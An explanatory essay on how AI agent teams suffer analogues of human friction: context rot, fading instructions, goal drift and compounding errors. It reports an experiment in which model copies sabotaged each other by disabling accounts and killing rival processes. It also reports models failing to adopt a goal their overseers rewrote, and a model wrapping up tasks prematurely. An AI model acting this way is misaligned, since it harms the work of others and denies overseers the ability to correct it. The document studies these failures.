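# Machine analogues of fatigue, confusion and misread orders in AI agents

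## Which human failings was copying supposed to remove?

An AI agent is a language model (a network trained to continue text) that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using software tools and reading the results. The model is a file of numbers, so anyone with the file and enough computers can run a thousand identical agents. Some writers expect organisations of such copies to avoid the failings that wear down human staffs and armies, because software does not sleep, tire or become demoralised. But agents fail in ways that look similar, even without an attacker. Their accuracy can drop as a job gets longer, and one mistake can lead to the next. Irrelevant material distracts them, they interpret vague orders differently from one another, and instructions get lost when one agent summarises its work for another.

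### Friction

The classic account of how armies wear down is in *On War* (1832), by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. He writes that everything in war is simple, "but the simplest thing is difficult", and he calls what makes it difficult friction. He compares a campaign to a journey. A traveller expects to finish the last two stages of the day easily, by post-horse on a good road. At the next-to-last station there are no horses, or only bad ones. The country then turns hilly, the roads are poor, night falls, and the traveller ends up glad of a miserable bed.

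Armies meet this trouble everywhere because they consist of people. Even the least important man in a battalion can delay it or throw it into disorder, so a disciplined battalion may not carry out its commander's order as the single unit it is in theory. Danger and physical exertion make this worse, and Clausewitz ranked them as the greatest causes of the trouble. Weather adds to it when fog keeps a report from reaching the general or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

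In the next chapter Clausewitz asked what could reduce this friction and found only one remedy, an army's habituation to war. Habit steadies the body under exertion, the mind in danger and the judgement against first impressions, but a general cannot give it to his troops. Peacetime exercises are a weak substitute, and Clausewitz's only other suggestion was to take in a few foreign officers who had seen fighting. People cannot transfer their experience directly to others, but every copy of a trained model starts with the weights that training produced.

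### The case for copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, applied this idea to companies made up of future AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. Patel was only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms would work. Its main example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees and learns about the company from filtered reports. An AI equivalent could run on as many chips as Google gave it. Copies would replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change, answer every customer and conduct every negotiation, all guided by a single vision.

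Parts of the argument predate today's language models. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences* credits a 2010 work by Shulman with the point that being able to copy, delete and restore minds improves coordination. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* lists "goal coordination" alongside easy duplication, arguing that large groups of humans almost never share exactly the same goals.

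Copying, on this view, promises to cure uneven skill, divided aims, bodily fatigue and miscommunication. The support for these promises varies a good deal.

Uneven skill is the easiest failing to remove by copying. Once a firm has one first-rate engineer as software, Patel argues, the next costs pennies, and the firm can duplicate whole teams whose members already work well together. Exact copies are equally skilled by definition, but later in the essay the central executive sends out inexact, "distilled" copies, each specialised for a job such as running a data centre. Those would differ in what they know as well as in their duties.

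Economists call divided aims the principal-agent problem, in which someone hired to serve a firm serves something else. Patel argues that a firm of copies would not have this problem internally, since the same executive fills every post. But Patel expects the problem to be worse than it is now between shareholders and managers, because shareholders who know roughly nothing must trust managers who know everything. The claim about the inside of the firm assumes that a copy's aims come from what it is, but an agent's aims on a given day come largely from what somebody has told it to do.

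The essay offers almost no argument about bodily fatigue, because Patel thinks readers already picture a worker who never clocks off. The military literature is more explicit. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, sorts the Clausewitzian sources of friction into danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance, and supposes that a superintelligent commander would adjust to events at once and never let up. In theory such a machine "would suffer almost no friction". Compagnoni concedes that perfect knowledge is out of reach, because a representation of events never quite matches the events, but still concludes that the machine would have no friction compared with humans. This reasoning depends on superintelligence, which copying does not supply. The point about exertion, however, already holds for present machines, because the numbers that make up a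 model are the same after ten thousand steps of work as before the first.

The boldest forecast in Patel's essay is that there would be approximately no miscommunication ever again. This forecast rests only partly on copying. Patel also expects models to exchange latent representations, the internal numbers a network computes on the way to its output, whereas people have to put their thoughts into words. Present agent teams communicate in text, through forums, shared files and databases. Patel suggests in a footnote that firms may want to keep communication in discrete units anyway, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into something useful. But a narrow channel also loses information, so two copies can misunderstand each other as two people would.

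### How an agent works

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training sets. In ordinary use they stay as training left them. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of one, and everything it can read at a given moment is its context: instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier actions and its own previous output. From the context the model computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

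p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the calculation again. T is the "temperature". A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, while a low one concentrates it on the top-scoring tokens. By convention, a temperature of 0 means the software always picks the token with the highest score.

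Text can't act on its own, so an agent also needs a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model tools and runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on permissions and the user's request. The model responds with a tool request, perhaps for a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the result and sends the whole text back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

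Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless and sends the full history with each one. The model therefore carries nothing from one call to the next except what is in the text it receives. An agent that has worked all morning differs from a fresh one in its context and in the files it has changed. The context keeps growing because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The harness replaces the history with something shorter before it fills the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call.

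### What copying fixes and what it leaves free

Two copies have the same weights, so from the same context they should compute the same probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding (also called the harness) and their underlying model. Copying keeps the model the same, and a firm can standardise the harness as well. Copies can still differ through random sampling and through their context, which includes the orders they receive from someone else.

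Engineers can remove chance from a model's answers, but setting the temperature to 0 is not enough. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so other people's requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model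 picks.

When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to keep a fixed order, all 1,000 answers matched. The fix was slower, though. In a test on a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A stray token hardly matters in a short biography, but in an agent's loop it enters the context and all later output builds on it.

Different orders can divide copies much more sharply. In one experiment, Anthropic ran three copies of the same model, each ordered to translate the same Python program into a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage, disabling accounts and writing scripts to find and kill their rivals' processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older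 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

The truces partly support Patel, since a readiness to make peace comes from the weights, which every copy shares. But the weights did not prevent the quarrel. Copies in a firm have common aims only to the extent that someone gives them compatible orders, and orders can divide a group in tamer settings too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday jobs in which several users share something, such as a budget, and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities, roughly what one would recommend to a human committee, helped where the agents shared a budget.

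Two copies of a model can interpret the same order differently if their contexts differ. Suppose two copies work on a software team. One has spent the morning correcting malformed sample customer records that the team's tests rely on, and the other has spent it deleting unused files to free disk space. Both then receive the message "Clean up the old test data before the release." The first copy corrects the remaining records, while the second deletes the folder. Each reading is sensible given that copy's context. Two human clerks might also have read the message differently, but they would have differed in sleep, temper and ability as well. The copies differ only in their contexts, so swapping those would swap their behaviour, apart from random variation.

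A harness could close the gap between copies by giving each the other's history, which nobody can do for clerks. But Anthropic observes that passing context between agents takes about as many resources as acting on it. Context windows are also finite, and much of the benefit of using many agents comes from having them read different things.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an existing experimental organisation of this kind. Its 1,000 agents, a lead and 999 helpers all running on one Anthropic model, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. The run also used two measures that a staff officer would recognise. The helpers had instructions to ask the lead when a task was unclear, and the harness sent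 the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

The run is strong evidence that copies can work together on a very large job. But in an earlier project, where agents had to produce the proof for the first time, the first attempts failed. The agents had identical weights, but they didn't know what the others were doing. Martin reports that they lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively until they moved to a platform that kept a shared record of which pieces remained unproved.

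Friction may therefore return through the remaining differences between copies, as it did with the noon message, or through a defect in the weights, which every copy would have from the start. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that language models, like humans, "lose focus or experience confusion" at a certain point as their contexts grow. If that weakness is in the model, every added copy will have it too, whereas human soldiers do not all tire at the same time. Engineers would need to measure how much friction returns in each of these ways and how much of it they can remove.

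## Do agents get worse as their context grows?

As an agent works, its context fills with search results, error messages, abandoned plans and its own earlier output. In most published tests, accuracy falls as the context grows, often long before the window is full. Engineers call this decline "context rot". Its size varies greatly between models, and some forms that were obvious in 2025 had largely disappeared from newer models within months.

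### Attention over a longer text

Nearly all current language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. At each layer of the network, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what sort of information would be useful at that point in the text, the key represents what sort of information a token carries, and the value is the information itself. The model compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives a score s_j for each. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax, the same function that turns its final scores into probabilities:

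a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Finally, it multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results. The weights always sum to 1, and exp(s) is never zero, so every token in the context takes some share of that total.

Suppose the token containing the fact the model needs has an attention score of 5, and every other token has a score of 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the relevant token gets 148/(148 + 100), or 60% of the attention weight, when there are 100 other tokens. With 1,000 others it gets 13%, and with 10,000 it gets about 1.5%. To get 60% with 10,000 others, it would need a score of 9.6.

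Real models do better than this toy example because they run many attention calculations side by side, and training can make some of these produce very large gaps between scores. But this ability may not carry over to longer texts. A guide to context rot by the software project Plannotator, last reviewed in July 2026, cites a proof that a trained softmax circuit can lose sharpness when it chooses among more items than it was trained on. The guide rightly adds that this does not mean softmax causes every failure in a long session.

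### Why position matters

Attention does not account for token order by itself, so designers add information about position. Many models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. A model must learn from its training texts how to use a fact 50,000 tokens back, and it may do this badly if those texts seldom require it.

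Nelson Liu and colleagues made the problem famous with *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when the answer was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle, as *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts.

Not every language model shows that curve. *HELMET* (2024) tested six positions in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text. In long inputs, they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start. Training can also flatten the curve. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a small Mistral model trained on synthetic questions, each with its answer in a passage of about 128 tokens somewhere in a much longer text. This training largely removed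 the model's difficulty with information in the middle.

### Does length do harm by itself?

Longer tasks are usually harder too, because there is more text to look through and more of it resembles the right answer. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tried to hold difficulty constant while increasing the length of the input in *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on tasks as simple as copying out a series of repeated words. Performance still became less reliable as the input grew.

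Hong says *Context Rot* began with coding agents that, late in a run, would repeat the same mistake several times or lose critical information from earlier on. In the experiments, models unexpectedly found a fact slightly more easily when the surrounding text was shuffled. Dilution alone does not predict this, because shuffling leaves the number of tokens unchanged. Hong cautions that the results describe models as of July 2025 and that more training may well make performance more consistent.

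In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse in long contexts only because they fail to find the relevant text. They took short problems in arithmetic, mathematics, general knowledge and coding, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence word for word. At the greatest length, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, could do this for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy in answering those problems still fell by 24.2%.

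The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell, though by less. In a stricter version, they changed the attention calculation so that the padding received no weight. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47%. Dilution cannot explain that fall, because the softmax ran over the same tokens as in the short problem and only the distance between them had changed. In another test, the researchers put the blank space before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20%, which the distance between the two cannot explain. Dilution and position therefore each seem able to lower accuracy on their own.

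Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the other model in these tests, are small and old. Larger commercial models were less affected by blank space. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the addition task at any length. On school mathematics, Gemini improved, while GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 percentage points. A Claude model lost 68 points on general knowledge, but the Claude results may contain a copying error, since they are identical for two unrelated tasks.

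Du and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, in which the model first recites the relevant evidence and then answers from that recitation without the long text. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a standard long-text test. The method only works if the model can find the evidence.

### Long searches

Those experiments gave a model one long text, but an agent builds its context step by step. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied that process in four Chinese models with public weights in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*. In a typical question, the agent had to find an aircraft's serial number using only clues, such as a top speed of over 1,000 kilometres per hour and a record for intercontinental flight time. It could search and read pages for up to 100 turns. Another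 model then sorted the endings by whether the answer was right and whether the agent's last piece of reasoning expressed doubt. Its sorting matched that of human judges in 98.7% of the cases they checked.

These were the endings on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, as percentages of all searches:

| Model | Correct | Wrong, confident | Wrong, uncertain | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
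| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 |

None of these searches filled the context window. The average Qwen3.5 search ended at about 58,000 tokens out of 256,000, and the average GLM-4.7 search at 67,000 out of about 200,000. Confident mistakes tended to come early. In longer searches, accuracy dropped sharply, and most runs ended with a low-confidence wrong answer or no answer.

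Hard questions lead to long searches, so difficulty could explain much of this pattern. But Xia and colleagues found that giving up and doubtful guessing were common among the failures even on questions that a model answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts. They also compared GLM-4.7 searches with a similar share of fruitless steps, and the longer ones were generally more likely to end in giving up or a doubtful guess.

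In a more direct test, reported in an earlier version of the study, Xia and colleagues deleted everything except the latest three turns from the context at every step. The agents almost stopped giving up, but many more searches ended without any answer. This is strong evidence that the accumulated record causes the stopping, though it leaves open whether the stopping is a defect. An agent that has looked in sixty places without success has a reason to stop, and it loses that reason when its record is deleted. The revised version of the study also attributes the stopping to accumulated traces of failed exploration. Still, stopping is a mistake on a question the model can usually answer, and telling the agents to carry on barely helped. With up to two such prompts per search, GLM-4.7's rate of giving up or guessing wrongly when unsure went from 58.2% to 57.8%.

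Changing the context worked better. The researchers tried seven methods of three kinds: summarising the history, deleting old material, and giving parts of the search to sub-agents that return only a summary. Sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5, raising its accuracy on BrowseComp from 35% to 54%, but they increased tool calls per question from 22 to 57, and 30% of the searches hit the turn limit. For the weaker GLM-4.7, sub-agents were among the worst options, and a mixture of summarising and deleting gave the best balance of accuracy and resource use.

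One comparison suggests that early stopping reduces accuracy less than the table implies. When Qwen3.5 summarised its history at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, the share of searches in which it gave up or submitted a doubtful wrong answer fell from 20.2% to 2.4%. Accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, while unfinished searches rose from 16% to 38%. Most of the searches that no longer stopped early apparently used up their turns without finding the answer.

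Another remedy is to run the agent several times, each with a fresh context, and take a majority vote. Eight Qwen3.5 runs combined this way scored 52.7% on BrowseComp, and 62.3% when the researchers first discarded the runs that had given up or ended in doubt. The study left out closed models such as GPT-5.4 because their makers usually encrypt the reasoning. It also covers only search, and agents that write software may fail differently.

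### Hurrying to finish

Some models have also stopped early because of the context limit itself. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, notes that Cognition had to rewrite its coding agent Devin for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model tracked its own context length and summarised aggressively near the end. According to fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, it also took shortcuts and wrapped up tasks too soon. Its estimates of the remaining space were very precise but consistently too low.

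Anthropic saw the same behaviour, which it calls "context anxiety". Summarising the older history in place did not stop it. The harness had to clear the whole context and start a fresh agent with a written handoff, which added cost and delay. The trigger here was the model's estimate of how much context it had left, whereas the search agents stopped with most of their context windows empty.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour disappeared when the same harness ran with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, and that the resets had become "dead weight". These are engineers' observations rather than controlled experiments, but they suggest that not every model hurries as its context window fills.

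### Instructions that fade

Agents also have to keep following orders that they received at the start. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, complained about this in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison posted in January 2025. Beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, Gauthier wrote, every model seemed to get confused, and models stopped obeying their system prompts, the standing instructions at the top of the context. The instructions were still there. (Summaries can also delete an instruction outright, which is a different failure.)

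Gamage (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. Twelve models investigated a fault in a simulated web application. In the second turn, each read a file with eight rules about the form of its answers. Three were requirements, such as including the incident number INC-08453, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At some point between turn 5 and turn 25, a scripted prompt called for a detailed incident report, and software checked the report against every rule.

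Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Qwen 3.5's compliance fell from 60% to 10%. Both models included the incident number every time, so a supervisor who checked only for that would see nothing wrong. Even the longest trials reached only about 35,000 tokens.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements last, but some of the detailed results don't fit that pattern. At turn 25 Mistral still obeyed the ban on the word "however" every time and the ban on the first person in 97% of reports. Qwen never ended even half its reports with a required phrase. Mistral's compliance fell most on the bans on bullet points and code blocks, which a model would normally use in a technical report. Models may be most likely to stop following a rule when it opposes a strong habit.

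Gamage attributes the fading to dilution, in which the rules from turn 2 compete with a growing amount of later text. Imitation is another possible explanation. Each reply that opens with the required word "STATUS:" gives the model an example to copy, whereas leaving out a bullet point does not. Breaking a rule also leaves an example, so early lapses may encourage later ones. Gamage favours dilution but concedes that the experiment cannot show how much imitation helps the model keep following the requirements.

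One of Gamage's own tests is evidence against the simplest version of dilution, in which only the number of tokens matters. The test added 20 tool descriptions to the context, either detailed ones for cloud-computing tools or neutral padding at least as long. On that version of dilution, the padding should have done as much harm as the detailed descriptions. It accounted for only 38% of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the added text evidently mattered too.

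The fading is not universal either. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, broke a rule in only two of 363 trials, and Gamage could not establish why. For models that do lose rules, Gamage recommends repeating the rules before they fade, at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3.

Agents can drift from their objectives as well as from rules of style. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with an explicit goal, such as maximising profits. The agent then received news stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders that favoured a competing goal, such as lowering carbon emissions, but it was never ordered to change its goal. The researchers measured drift against an agent under no such pressure. If that agent put 80% of its budget into shares that fitted the assigned goal and the pressured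 agent put in 60%, the drift was 0.2.

All four models drifted to some degree. When the prompt stated the profit goal plainly, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A blunter prompt, which told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal", cut the drift significantly, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. As the context grew, the models became more likely to continue patterns already in it.

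A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models through the same simulation with a strongly worded prompt in *Inherited Goal Drift*. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed practically no drift over 30 steps, though the older GPT-4o-mini still drifted. In a second test, each newer model took over the fund with the history of one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the trading tests.

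In a third test, which involved no weaker predecessor, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Sonnet that writes out its reasoning first usually adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. For some models, 15 steps of past behaviour outweighed the new instruction, even though it stayed at the top of the context.

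### Longer windows and newer models

Context windows have grown much faster than the evidence about how well models use them. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020. By July 2026, according to Plannotator, Claude Fable 5 had a window of a million tokens and the GPT-5.6 models had 1.05 million. The best-known tests of how models handle long texts are older than these models, and many stop at much shorter lengths. In RULER, which includes tasks that require combining several facts, only half of the models performed satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens. In NoLiMa, where the question and the relevant passage share no obvious words, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they did on short texts.

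Those figures are too old to describe current models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was substantially better than its predecessor at finding information in long contexts. The company's coding harness had split each project into short sprints to keep the model coherent, but its engineers removed the sprints with Opus 4.6. They kept a separate agent to check the finished work, and it still helped on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

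Models now find a plainly worded fact in a long text more easily than they choose between several plausible versions of the same instruction. A bigger context window can make that choice harder. As Plannotator points out, a million-token context may hold obsolete plans alongside the current one, and the model still has to work out which one the team wants it to follow.

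## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

An agent's mistakes, such as a wrong total or a failed command, also stay in its context, the text that the model reads before every later step. A later step may rely on the wrong result and come out wrong even though the model carried it out correctly. The model may also become more likely to make new mistakes, which researchers call self-conditioning. Controlled tests in 2025 found self-conditioning in ordinary language models but not in thinking models, which write out reasoning before they answer. Tests from 2026 show that thinking models can also self-condition, although the best ones lose little accuracy.

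### The arithmetic of long tasks

Errors would limit long tasks even if they had no effect on one another. Suppose a job has t steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and nobody repairs a mistake. The chance of completing the job is then

P(success) = p^t

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 90% chance of completing ten steps and a 37% chance of completing a hundred. Researchers often turn this around and ask how long a job can get before the success rate falls to some level s. Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

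H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5), an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has a horizon of about 693. Requiring an 80% chance instead shortens the 99% agent's horizon to about 22 steps. When p is close to 1, the horizon at s = 0.5 is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

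### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta, used this arithmetic to argue that language models are a dead end. He presented the argument in March 2023 at a New York University debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, and repeated it in later lectures. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. On his slide, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

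In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that with an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer falls to one half after about 70 tokens. With a rate of 0.1%, this takes about 700 tokens. Miranda accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

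The assumption that every token has the same error rate is doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk, because the coherence of the whole text depends on them. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and 980 others with a 0.001% error rate. The answer would be correct about 81% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

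LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter disputed the idea that errors are permanent. The commenter noted that a model can write down a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer, so its chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Another participant objected that models learn from human writing, which contains few examples of how to continue after the odd mistakes that models make, so they may handle their own mistakes badly. This objection gives a reason to expect self-conditioning that doesn't depend on LeCun's formula.

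Agents now routinely write correct work far longer than 700 tokens. The thousand agents that wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are an extreme case, but they could run a proof checker and try again when it rejected a step. Miranda suggests that such a checker may matter more than whether the model writes one token at a time. LeCun, however, repeated at a seminar in September 2025 that these models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI.

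The formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tiny gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138, and the next quarter of a percentage point doubles it again. On a test made of short questions, the same improvement would look like a plateau.

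*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* describes the pessimist's view of the same relationship, in which halving the error rate is "a truly outstanding feat" yet "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. The optimists and pessimists agree about the mathematics but disagree about how hard each halving will be, which is an engineering question. It is also unclear how well any such formula describes real agents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether reliability over long tasks follows any general theory.

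### A task that only needs adding up

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave the model the knowledge and the plan it needed, so that it could not fail for lack of either. Each prompt contained a dictionary that gave common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If the words were "alone" (46), "brain" (−45) and "doubt" (−64), the correct replies would be 46, 1 and −63. The model had to answer without writing out any working.

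The main test used seven models with public weights from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. All except the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, an agent's chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

The models looked up numbers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, and they added pairs of numbers almost perfectly too. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up the numbers.

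Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, which ignores inherited mistakes. Suppose the model replies 47 instead of 46 to "alone" and then 2 to "brain". The second total is wrong, but the model subtracted 45 correctly, so the second turn counts as accurate. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, calls this kind of inherited mistake a cascade error. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, but it would have stayed level if the models had only been carrying old mistakes forward.

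### Planting mistakes in the history

The longer context could explain that fall, since models often do worse as their contexts grow. To separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long in every version, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the mistakes.

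Both length and planted mistakes reduced accuracy. Even with a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose.

Length alone had little effect on the larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But planted mistakes still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights. A history full of wrong sums is a set of such examples, so the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, so their size doesn't protect them from continuing a pattern of mistakes.

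### Why thinking models did better

By contrast, the Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter what share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. First, developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, so the models may be less likely to produce just the most probable continuation. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each new turn afresh. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found no references to earlier answers, so the models were presumably adding up the whole list again each time. Starting over is feasible with a hundred small numbers, but an agent that has spent a morning changing a company's files has to take its earlier changes into account.

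There is some evidence for each explanation. An ordinary Gemma 3 model lasted longer when the researchers left fewer earlier turns in its context, which supports the fresh-start explanation. This fix suits a running total, where each step depends only on the latest figure. The evidence for training is less direct. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. They trained models to correct artificial errors inserted into reasoning, but this barely helped. Even when a model caught its own error, it often made the same one again. The artificial errors differed too much from the models' real ones, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model practice with its own errors.

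Written reasoning alone does not seem to prevent self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues prompted ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, left that reasoning in the history and still found the effect.

Thinking also lets a model carry out many more steps within one turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy per step were constant, it would be 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that would be hard to detect in a short test. The figures are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

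### What a first mistake changes

Ordinary errors and the growing context must account for Qwen3-32B's failure within 15 turns, not self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed at its first mistake, and until then the history contained no mistakes to affect the model. Self-conditioning affects how much worse a run gets after that first mistake.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this. Every step has a basic error rate q, and each earlier error raises the rate by c. The average error rate at step t is then

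q_t = q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

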